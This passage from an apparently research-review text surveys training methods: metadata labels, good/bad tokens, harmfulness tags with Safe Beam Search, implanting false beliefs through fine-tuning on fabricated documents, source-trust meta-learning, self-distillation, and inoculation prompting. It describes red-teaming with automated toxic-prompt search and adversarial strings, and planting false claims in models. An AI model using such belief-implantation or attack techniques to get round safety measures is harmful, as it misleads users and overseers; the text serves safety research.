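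A label can have a strong effect on the finished model even if it did not speed up training. In their first study, Fan and colleagues generated text from

z(without label) + γ [z(with label) − z(without label)],

where z stands for the model's scores for each possible next token. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary output with the label, and a larger γ exaggerates the label's effect. They gave a model trained on topic and format the label for a fashion blog and asked it to explain why Julius Caesar was assassinated. With γ = 2, the answer was "of his taste in makeup". These were the same labels that had left the benchmark score at 46.7. When the researchers put suitable ones in the benchmark prompts, the score rose to 47.5.

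In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated the effect of labels in training from their effect when the model is used. They trained models on news articles, with or without each article's address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, supplying first one country and then another for each. The table gives the share of questions for which the model's preference moved toward the right answer for both countries.

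| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both kinds of model received the country in the prompt. Without it, the two versions of each question would be identical and the share would be zero. Training with labels made the models more responsive to the country, but increasing model size had a much larger effect. In tests of how well the models predicted news from one continent, labels supplied when the model was used also appeared to matter more than labels supplied only in training.

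There is less evidence about how training with labels changes a model's use of the text itself once the labels are removed. In their second study, Fan and colleagues probed models for a document's topic, quality and author, and the ordinary model scored lowest on all three. Higuchi and colleagues had found the opposite for short texts. The two results are compatible because Fan and colleagues read the activations at up to the hundredth token, by which point the gap in the grammar study had mostly closed. Neither result shows whether the model uses this information. A more direct test would rewrite a question in a casual style without changing its meaning, and check whether a model trained with addresses changes its answers less than an ordinary model does.

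Castillo and colleagues designed their model to rely on the signal as much as possible, and they keep the signal in use. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives a description of the next stretch of text, built from 844 possible features, through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. In use, the model predicts these features for itself unless someone sets them. The value of the signal in training is the uncertainty it removes beyond what the earlier text already does:

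I(Y; F | C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C, F),

where C is the earlier text, F the features, Y the text to be predicted and H the average uncertainty. To increase this quantity, they spliced the training documents so that the earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next. The finished model responded more strongly to its features than comparable open models did to prompts or to direct changes in their activations. It also withstood adversarial prompts that overrode those other methods.

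## Labels that mark training text as bad, false or unreliable

The labels in the previous section mostly described where a text came from or what it was about. Developers can also attach a judgement, for example that a sentence is offensive, a claim is false or a source is unreliable. They could delete such text instead, but then the model might never learn what an insult or a conspiracy theory looks like.

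Developers may label training text as bad, false or unreliable so that the model produces such text only when the label is present, or so that it doesn't adopt what the text contains. Suppose a training document reports that a bridge collapsed in 1987, and a label marks the report as false. A model that mentions the collapse only after seeing the label meets the first aim. It fails the second if it suggests a detour around the bridge when someone asks for directions, because a model that behaves as though a claim were true believes it for practical purposes.

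### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a method called conditional training. An automatic scorer rated every sentence in the training text. The researchers put a "good" token before the sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.3 billion tokens of this text in the ordinary way, so it learned to predict the labels as well as the words. They tested the method on offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and badly formatted Python code.

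As in the Wikipedia and Reddit example, the label replaces the model's estimate of what kind of text comes next. Suppose an insult comes next in 40% of bad sentences and 0.1% of good ones. Without labels, if a hostile prompt makes a bad sentence 80% likely, the model gives the insult a probability of 32%. With the good token after the same prompt, the probability is 0.1%, provided the model relies on the token instead of its own estimate.

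To generate text, Korbak and colleagues started the model with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero. Otherwise the model could have written the bad token and continued with text to match. In the experiments on offensive language and personal information, they blocked both tokens, so later sentences had no label. The model had been trained on some unlabeled sentences, because they had left the label off a random 1% of the training sentences.

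The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Deleting the worst documents also worked well, and gave better results on code formatting. But for both code and personal information, deletion moved the model's output further from GPT-3's, a rough standard of general ability, than any other method did. Using the scores from the start of training also helped. The rate of personal information violations was 0.0013 when the labels were present throughout, 0.0018 when the scores influenced only the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they influenced only the last tenth.

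Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. After ten rounds, replies to the most effective prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.96 with the ordinary model and 0.16 with the one trained on labels. The average score over all the prompts was still rising, so a longer search would probably have found more effective ones.

With conditional training, the model still learns the unwanted text. It learns to write such text after the bad token, so the protection depends on keeping that token out of the input. Castillo and colleagues also point out that developers must choose the labels before pretraining and start again if they later want to control something else.

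### Harmfulness tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a label to detect harmful text. They scored web text for harmfulness and inserted a special tag at random positions in the harmful passages only, with the number of tags equal to 5% of the passage's length. Because the model learns to predict the tag along with the words, the probability it gives the tag indicates how harmful the text seems. For example, if the text so far is 40% likely to come from a tagged passage, that probability should be about 0.4 × 5%, or 2%.

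Their generation method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several partial responses and considers possible next tokens for each. It checks how likely the tag is to follow each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most likely continuations among the rest. Unlike with the good token, developers therefore don't need to put a label in the prompt.

The researchers combined the tags with other changes to the training data. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added articles on the ethics involved. The table shows how often 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests. All were safety-trained and then fine-tuned on math problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

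| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

The full method, with both tags and search, reduced the rate to 8.4%. This result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the tags' effect on the model and how much came from how the search used them. Removing harmful text altogether made the model less safe than leaving it in, which supports labelling or rewriting it instead.

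Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow requests. About 30% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. The model with late tags had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten passages and refusals, so the timing of the tags may account for only part of the gap. They tried tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% worked best.

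*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, varied when the interventions began. Models trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens before the tags, rewritten passages and refusals were introduced. With ordinary generation, starting the interventions at 20% or 60% produced the safest models immediately after pretraining, and training on safe text alone throughout produced the least safe. After fine-tuning on math, starting at 20% worked best.

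Safe Beam Search usually worked best when the tags were present from the start of training. A classifier trained on the model's activations could also separate harmful from safe text most cleanly in these models. This makes sense if the search depends on detecting harmful text well and the model gets better at that with practice. But when attackers added character strings optimized to defeat the model, the search worked much better if the tags had been introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training. With ordinary generation, the starting point made no noticeable difference to these attacks. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues note that more of this data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

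### Mentioning a claim and believing it

These experiments measure what models write. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* that a label can control when a model mentions a claim with almost no effect on whether the model believes it. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. They put the same short prefix before every document, excluded it from the loss, and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text.

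Without these precautions, the model sometimes brought up the claim in answers to distantly related questions. The prefix made this rarer than with added web text alone. It also left the model almost unable to identify which false claim it had recently trained on. The model still used the claim when it was relevant, for instance in code for a smart oven. It had apparently learned to bring up the subject after the prefix, but to treat the claim as true with or without the prefix.

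The prefix had no meaning, so it gave no reason to doubt the documents. But belief also hardly changed when Slocum and colleagues varied more informative signs of credibility, rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

### Learning which source to trust

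A label can affect what a model believes if the model has had a chance to learn what the label means. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this by replacing the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which link an alias to a name, and on questions and answers about the person behind the alias. Each definition contained one of two tags, both random strings of letters.

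| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, questions and answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, new definition | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Test | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

In stage 1, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. Stage 2 contained only new definitions, so the model gained nothing by treating the tags differently. It still answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs, each with new random tags. The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them to answer questions.

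The tags had no effect when half the definitions with each tag were true, and their effect grew as they became better predictors of whether a definition was true. When 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true, compared with 5% of those with the unreliable tag, the model relied on the tag even for the exceptions. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, although the training answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

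When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, however, the model did better on definitions with a third, previously unseen tag than on those with the reliable tag. Stage 1 may therefore have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. The researchers have no explanation for this result, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages.

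They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. One possible mechanism involves gradients. A training step on a definition lowers the loss on a related question by roughly

η |g₁| |g₂| cos θ,

where η is the step size, g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the definition and the question, and θ is the angle between them. If both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01, a cosine of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.003, and a cosine of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.001. The researchers measured these angles for new definitions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were better aligned under the reliable tag.

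In theory, larger training batches should weaken this alignment. They did weaken the effect, but they also lowered performance on everything else, so the test is inconclusive. Alternatively, the model may store definitions with different tags in different places and learn to retrieve them from only one. Probes of the model's activations during a question did not reveal which tag had accompanied the alias, so the model probably does not check the tag at that point. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as inference to an explanation, in which the model adopts the view of each source that best explains the answers.

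Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. However, all their datasets were artificial, and the effect appeared on direct questions about names only when the name came last in the definition.

### Claims flagged as false

*Negation Neglect* (May 2026) trained models on documents that presented fabricated claims but clearly flagged them as false. Belief in the claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. It rose to 92.4% when the documents had no flags, so the flags reduced belief by only 3.8 percentage points.

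Models mostly did learn a negation when it was part of the sentence that made the claim, as in "the bridge did not collapse", rather than a separate warning in a document that said "the bridge collapsed". The problem affected behavior as well as facts, because models could also adopt the behavior in chats flagged as malicious.

The training objective offers a possible reason. A model lowers its loss by making the words of the document more likely, and a warning doesn't change those words. If every document about the collapse has a warning, nothing in the data penalizes a model that makes the claim more likely everywhere. Suppose the log-odds that the model repeats the claim are

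−4 + b + sf,

where b is a general shift, f is a shift that applies only next to a warning, and s is the strength with which the warning registers (zero when there is none). Before training, b and f are zero and the model repeats the claim 2% of the time. Training on documents with warnings raises the log-odds to 4, or 98%, which requires b + sf = 8. Each step changes f by s times as much as it changes b. If s = 1, both end at 4, and without a warning the model repeats the claim half the time. If s = 0.5, b ends at 6.4, and the model repeats the claim 92% of the time without a warning.

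This sketch treats the warning as a cue and ignores its meaning, so it can't show that models fail to understand warnings. It does show why contrast matters, because documents that denied the collapse and carried no warning would push b back down. Korbak and colleagues' training text had this contrast, since it contained good and bad sentences on similar subjects.

### Why some labels work and others do not

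A dedicated token might work better than a warning in prose because it always looks the same and has no other use. The good and bad tokens, the harmfulness tags and the random strings are all of this type. But the prefix that left belief in the cake claim intact was too, so a dedicated marker isn't enough. None of these experiments compares a token with a sentence of the same meaning with everything else fixed.

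Distance from the claim has more direct support, since *Negation Neglect* found that models mostly learned negations within the sentence and largely ignored flags outside it. But moving the negation into the sentence also changes the words that the model learns to predict, so distance may not be the cause. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test that skipped stage 1 and used "is" and "is not" as the tags, which put the negation right next to the claim. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly for names, but not when asked for facts such as the person's country.

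A label may also work because it is present when the model is used. The good token is in the prompt, and Safe Beam Search checks the harmfulness tag at every step. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false claims, with a special field before each document stating its claim. They added some true claims so that the field wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They put new false claims in the field and asked the model simple questions about them. The model acted on the claim, without attributing it to the prompt, 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. Under pressure, it abandoned the claim more often than models trained on a single claim did. These tests show how strongly a model can respond to a label in the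 prompt, but not whether it believes the training claims when the field is absent.

A label doesn't have to be present in use to affect belief, since the questions about Darwin and Curie contained no tags. That experiment also gives the cleanest support for another explanation, that models need evidence of what a label means. The tags were random strings, so their different effects could only have come from their record in stage 1, and those effects grew with the strength of the record. The famous institutions in the cake documents had no such record within the experiment, although the model had presumably read about them in pretraining. A direct test would first train a model on flagged claims that other documents contradict and unflagged claims that they confirm, then check whether it still believes new flagged claims.

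## Language models that learn from a copy of themselves holding the answer

The labels in the last two sections were part of the training text. In context distillation, developers put extra text in a model's prompt, collect the outputs, and train the model to produce them without that text. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to 2022 work by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who wanted models to keep the behavior that instructions, examples or scratch work had produced. A company with a three-page system prompt could use the method to get the same behavior without the prompt. Recontextualization also changes the prompt between generating a response and training on it, but developers use it to weaken an unwanted behavior.

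On-policy self-distillation applies the idea to a model's own attempts. The student receives a problem *x*, usually in mathematics, and writes a response *y*. The teacher is a copy of the same model, usually frozen, whose prompt also contains *a*, such as a worked solution. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's response it gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The method minimizes the average, over problems and responses, of

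(1/n) Σₜ D(qₜ‖pₜ), with pₜ = π(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) and qₜ = π₀(·|x, a, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, π is the student and π₀ is the teacher. D(q‖p) is the forward KL, and some versions use the reverse KL, D(p‖q), or a mixture of the two. Robert and Qader (2026) show in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that under forward KL, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is proportional to p − q. So if the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.05, training makes "wait" less likely.

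Generalized distillation also gives the teacher extra information, but its examples are fixed in advance. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher is a stronger model with the same input as the student, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls information-symmetric. Self-distillation needs no stronger model, and it provides a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole response. It can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 50 training steps on a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 0.66 GPU-hours, compared with 114 for reinforcement learning.

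### The imitation gap

Write q(v|a) for the probability that the teacher gives to action v when it sees *a*. As with the two annotators, a student that sees only *x* does best under forward KL by matching the average of the teacher's probabilities:

p(v) = Σₐ p(a|x) q(v|a).

Under reverse KL, the student minimizes

Σᵥ p(v) [log p(v) − Σₐ p(a|x) log q(v|a)],

which is lowest when p(v) is proportional to exp(Σₐ p(a|x) log q(v|a)). That is the geometric mean of the teacher's policies, weighted by p(a|x) and rescaled to sum to 1.

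An average is a sensible forecast, as it was for the blurry photograph, but it can be a poor guide to action. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The student can open a door at once, or first check where the prize is, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The teacher already has the prize's location, so it opens the right door without checking. A student that averages the teacher's actions over the two cases opens each door half the time and earns 0.5 on average. It has learned to act as if it had the teacher's information. The best policy without that information is to check first, which earns 0.9. The difference of 0.4 is the imitation gap, and more training data will not close it.

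Reverse KL helps only a little. If the teacher is completely certain, every policy has an infinite reverse KL, because each action has zero probability under at least one of the teacher's two policies. Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.98 to the right door and 0.01 each to the wrong door and to checking. The forward-KL student checks 1% of the time and earns 0.504, while the reverse-KL student checks 4.8% of the time and earns 0.519.

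The gap arises because *a* differs between cases that look the same to the student. If *a* is the same system prompt in every example, there is only one teacher policy, and the student can match it exactly. Averaging can also preserve a rule that all the examples share. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, trained models on tasks with a hidden convention, such as doing arithmetic in base nine or using a compass rotated by 90 degrees. The teacher saw a full reference response to each problem, and the students could learn the convention because it never changed. They learned it much better when the teacher wrote the responses used for training, with almost no extra loss of general ability. This is probably because the students' own early attempts followed the old convention, so they seldom contained steps that used the new one.

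Worked solutions are a less clear case. A solution follows from its problem, so in principle the student already has all the information it needs. But a model that cannot find the solution before it starts writing is in much the same position as the student at the doors. It checks by trying a step, reconsidering it and going back.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the imitation

Providers of the strongest language models often hide the models' reasoning, so outsiders can see what an agent did but not why. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected records of a stronger agent's successful attempts and gave the teachers only the actions. Some teachers received every tool call with its arguments, some received only the tool names, and others received a hint that the model being trained had written from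 the record.

Their main method, π-Distill, trains the teacher and the student together as two roles of one set of weights. The teacher writes all the responses, and training maximizes α J(teacher) + (1 − α) J(student), where

J(teacher) = E[R(y)] − β D(q‖p)

J(student) = E[(p(y)/q(y)) R(y)] − β D(q‖p).

R is the reward for completing the task, and p and q now refer to whole responses. The first line trains only the teacher's role, and the second trains only the student's. The ratio p/q corrects for the fact that the teacher wrote the response, so in principle the student's reward term is the reward it would earn by itself. Setting α = 1 trains only the teacher's role, although the student may still improve because the two roles share weights. Setting α = 0 trains only the student's role, and α = 0.5 counts both roles equally.

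The KL term in the first line keeps the teacher close to what the student would do. Suppose β is 0.1, and the student at the doors already checks 90% of the time and opens each door blindly 5% of the time. The teacher's best policy gives each action a probability proportional to p·exp(R/β). The teacher then checks 87% of the time even though it knows where the prize is, so it no longer teaches the student to guess.

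Penaloza and colleagues also tested a form of on-policy self-distillation that maximizes R(y) − β D(p‖q) on the student's own responses. With β = 0.1 and the slightly uncertain teacher from the earlier example, this student would check 73% of the time instead of 4.8%. Most other studies use the same name for a method without a reward, so their objective favors checking only if the teacher does.

Penaloza and colleagues report that π-Distill beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on travel planning and simulated customer service, even when the fine-tuning data included the stronger agent's full reasoning. Their form of self-distillation also did so in some cases. Training the teacher and student together worked better than training the teacher first. Both π-Distill and self-distillation use rewards here, so these results do not isolate the effect of imitating an informed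 teacher.

### A teacher that stops hesitating

Self-distillation without a reward can worsen reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), all five reasoning models did worse on competition mathematics after learning from copies of themselves that saw the full solutions. The table shows the average percentage of correct attempts in three competitions for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

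| Teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2 |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8 |

The largest relative loss of the five was 17%, from 37.2 to 30.8, and the smallest was from 61.2 to 60.4. The two larger teachers differ only in whether they were given the solution, and adding it turned a gain into a loss.

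The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did as well as before or better, but at 32,000 tokens or more they generally did worse and wrote much shorter responses. The teacher could write short responses because it had the solution, but the students learned to do the same without having it. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm.

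Kaur and colleagues also scored the same attempts with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. At one point where the student had written "But wait", the teacher with the solution gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the student's probability. Training with a larger teacher that had the solution reduced Qwen3-1.7B's use of "wait" from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens. With a teacher that lacked the solution, the rate was 3.79. Having the solution also made a reasoning model less uncertain as a teacher. The share of positions where its most likely token had a probability below 25% fell from about 8% to 3.5%. In an instruction-tuned model, this share stayed near 6%.

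This is what we would expect from the door example if a model checks its work by hesitating. The evidence that fewer hesitation words caused the loss in accuracy is weaker, and Kaur and colleagues do not claim it. Across all five models, words that signal backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found similar pressure against such words both in the setup that improved their students and in the one that harmed them. Reducing that pressure hardly changed how often the students used the words.

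Instruction-tuned models, which answer without such long deliberation, gained more reliably, but not by much. On a number puzzle, Kaur and colleagues saw two of them improve from 55.3% to 55.9% and from 48.8% to 49.4%. Of the matching reasoning models, one fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, but the other rose from 67.9% to 69.5%, the largest gain of the four. Li and colleagues found a clearer difference on competition mathematics when training on attempts of at most 256 tokens. Two instruction-tuned models gained 3.4 and 1.1 points, while their reasoning counterparts lost 2.7 and 5.1. But Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.1 points in the same setting with its thinking mode on, so a model's type does not by itself determine whether it improves.

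### What the solution contributes

A student can improve after training with an informed teacher without having learned anything from the information. Many of the experiments use Qwen3 models, which can answer with a thinking mode on or off, and often only the teacher has it on. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026), the difference between teacher and student is split into two parts:

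log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

T is the teacher's distribution with the solution, N is the same teacher's distribution without it, and S is the student's distribution. The difference between T and N comes from the solution, and the difference between N and S comes from everything else, mainly the thinking mode. If teacher and student use the same mode, the difference between N and S is zero at the start of training.

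The table gives average scores for their 8-billion-parameter model, with the student's thinking mode off throughout. The math and science columns use different tests.

| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Trained on math | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Off | The right one | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Off | Another problem's | 67.6 | 53.7 |
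| On | The right one | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| On | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

The correct solution gave no consistent advantage. With a thinking teacher, it helped the two smaller models on several math competitions, but the smallest model did better on science without it.

Ichihara and colleagues tested a wider range of extra text. The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, with thinking off for both teacher and student.

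| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.2 |
| The right solution | 30.8 |
| Solutions to other math problems | 31.5 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8 |
| That solution with an error in it | 36.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 |
| Only the right final answer | 18.7 |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 1.2 |

The information in the correct solution therefore cannot explain most of the gain. The content of the prompt still mattered, since physics and trivial arithmetic made the student worse. The last row is strange because the teacher and student start out identical when nothing is added, so training should have changed little.

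Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, with six versions of each reference that all gave the same final answer. They turned thinking on for the teacher, off for the student during practice, and on for the student's test. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the right answer, 2.4 with a full reasoning trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six versions. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full trace added 2.0 points after 50 training steps, but after 100 steps all the students had fallen below their starting point.

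A teacher model that solves problems well when given the solution can still fail to pass that benefit on to its student. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher solved none of a set of hard problems by itself, but succeeded in 58.6% of attempts when given the solution. Yet even with the solution, teachers of three sizes flagged at most 25.5% of partial attempts that contained a mistake. Students tested with thinking off did better if their teacher had not seen the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion.

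Less detailed hints can work as well as full solutions. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared the full solution with a named strategy, a general way of framing the problem, its category, and the final answer alone. The framing did best at 4 billion parameters, scoring 64.8 against 63.4 for the full solution, and the strategy did best at 8 billion, scoring 68.2 against 66.7. At 1.7 billion the full solution was narrowly ahead. These scores use the best of eight checkpoints, chosen separately for each test, so they are probably too high. The comparison also had no run in which the teacher saw only the problem, so it does not show how much any of the hints contributed.

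The best evidence that the content can matter comes from traces written by a stronger model. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, trained a student model that answers questions about images. The student gained 3.7 points when the teacher received a stronger model's correct traces, 3.0 with the stronger model's incorrect traces, and 1.0 with the student's own correct traces. The gains were concentrated on problems that the stronger model could solve and the student could not. The student was instruction-tuned and had no separate thinking mode, so a mode switch cannot explain the gains. The researchers did not train a student with unrelated traces, but such traces changed the teacher's predictions much less.

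On text problems, correct and incorrect traces each raised the score by 1.95 points. The incorrect traces came from problems that the stronger model had solved at least once, so many were probably near misses. In addition, 69% of the student's responses hit the length limit before stating an answer, so a wrong answer had little chance to do harm. With direct fine-tuning on the traces, correct traces raised the score on image problems by 2.1 points and incorrect ones by 0.9, but on text problems correct traces lowered the score by 5.7 points while incorrect ones raised it by 0.6.

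### Why the studies disagree

Whether the student trains with thinking on explains part of the conflict. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and found that average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% when both teacher and student had used thinking during training. When only the teacher had used it, accuracy rose to 56.2%, or to 55.4% if the teacher didn't have the solution. Zhang and colleagues also saw a gain become a loss when they replaced the students' short direct answers with long reasoning, using the same problems and references. That change also altered how much of each response training covered, so the thinking mode may not be the only cause. Still, the mode helps reconcile the losses that Kaur and colleagues found with the gains elsewhere, because their reasoning models trained with thinking on. When they turned it off during training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy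 barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%.

The loss function is another source of conflict. Many versions cap how much each token can add to the forward KL. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.48 and 0.52. Each token's term is q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The terms are 0.0204 and −0.0196, which add up to 0.0008. If each term is capped at 0.0000001, the positive one almost vanishes and the total is −0.0196. Matching the teacher exactly would give a higher loss of zero, so training pushes the student further away. A cap of 0.05, which several of the studies use, would leave this example unchanged and matter only for larger disagreements.

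In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) observed models moving both toward and away from the teacher with thinking off. Without a cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved toward the teacher, its responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME score fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. With the tiny cap, Qwen3-8B moved away from the teacher, its responses grew from 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. When the researchers trained students to move away from the teacher, Qwen3-8B reached 73.8%, and it still reached 71.5% when the teacher saw irrelevant solutions. Training students away more strongly made their responses so long that they hit the limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

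They conclude that informed teachers control how much a student thinks but do not teach it what to think. Their experiments support this for models with thinking switched off, which have an unused ability that training can recover. Kaur and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same competition with thinking on, before any training. The image results fit the conclusion less well, because the source of the trace made a clear difference there.

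The cap may also explain the strange last row in the table from Ichihara and colleagues. If they used a similarly tiny cap, small numerical differences between identical models could have grown until the student's responses broke down. The students trained with the 1 + 1 example wrote 19,000 tokens on average, three times as many as those trained with the algebra solution. Shrestha and Tessier used the tiny cap whenever the teacher's thinking was off, including in the run where another problem's solution did best.

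The studies also disagree about final answers. Kaur and colleagues found them less harmful than full solutions, and Tian and colleagues found them about equally useful in the two larger models, but Li and colleagues found them worse. With short attempts, the average change over Li and colleagues' five models was +0.9 points for full solutions, −0.7 for unrelated ones and −3.7 for final answers alone. Kaur and colleagues' reasoning models wrote shorter responses after training with a mixed KL objective, while Li and colleagues' models wrote longer ones on average after training with a capped forward KL. The students may therefore have moved in different directions relative to their teachers. If so, a more informative teacher need not be more harmful. Switching from forward to reverse KL had no consistent effect. It increased the drop in performance from 4.4 to 30.3 points in Qwen3-4B but reduced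 it from 9.6 to 1.2 in a version trained only for reasoning.

Zuin and colleagues found that students learned more from a teacher whose weights slowly followed theirs than from a frozen one, but less when the weights followed too quickly. Studies that compared a frozen teacher with one that moved at a single speed could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on that speed.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Robert and Qader point out that one question in a 30-question competition is worth more than three points, and that scores from two random seeds can differ by as much as 15. They add that Qwen models, which most of these studies use, can improve even when the training signal is random. Averaging 12 or 16 attempts per question reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. Ichihara and colleagues, Shrestha and Tessier, and He and colleagues trained each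 version only once. Qiu and Agarwal trained most of theirs three times, but the uninformed teacher's 1.4-point advantage in their smallest model could still be due to chance.

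## Asking for an unwanted behavior during training so that it is not learned

Unlike self-distillation, where only the teacher's prompt contains the extra text, inoculation prompting puts extra text in the prompts of the model being trained. This text asks for the unwanted behavior that the training responses show. Without the request in its prompt, the trained model usually shows the behavior much less than it would if it had been trained on the same responses with ordinary prompts.

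### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took short math problems and rewrote the worked answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer who wanted the capitals without the Spanish would do the following:

1. Put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem, and leave the answers as they are.
2. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.
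3. Remove the system prompt and use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, then tested it on 100 general requests from another dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. The inoculated model, trained with a prompt asking for Spanish, almost never answered in Spanish during the test but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", the model instead learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals. Neither capitalized English nor ordinary Spanish had appeared in the training answers.

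In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish half had the Spanish prompt during training, the model reliably answered in French without the prompt. This is an easier case, because the French examples train the model directly on how to answer when the prompt is absent.

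The method can also weaken the habit the developer wants. GPT-4.1 was worse at learning to capitalize when the training prompt asked for Spanish. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered in capitalized English 75% of the time when the test prompt asked for concise answers and 35% of the time when it didn't.

### Emergent misalignment, backdoors and owls

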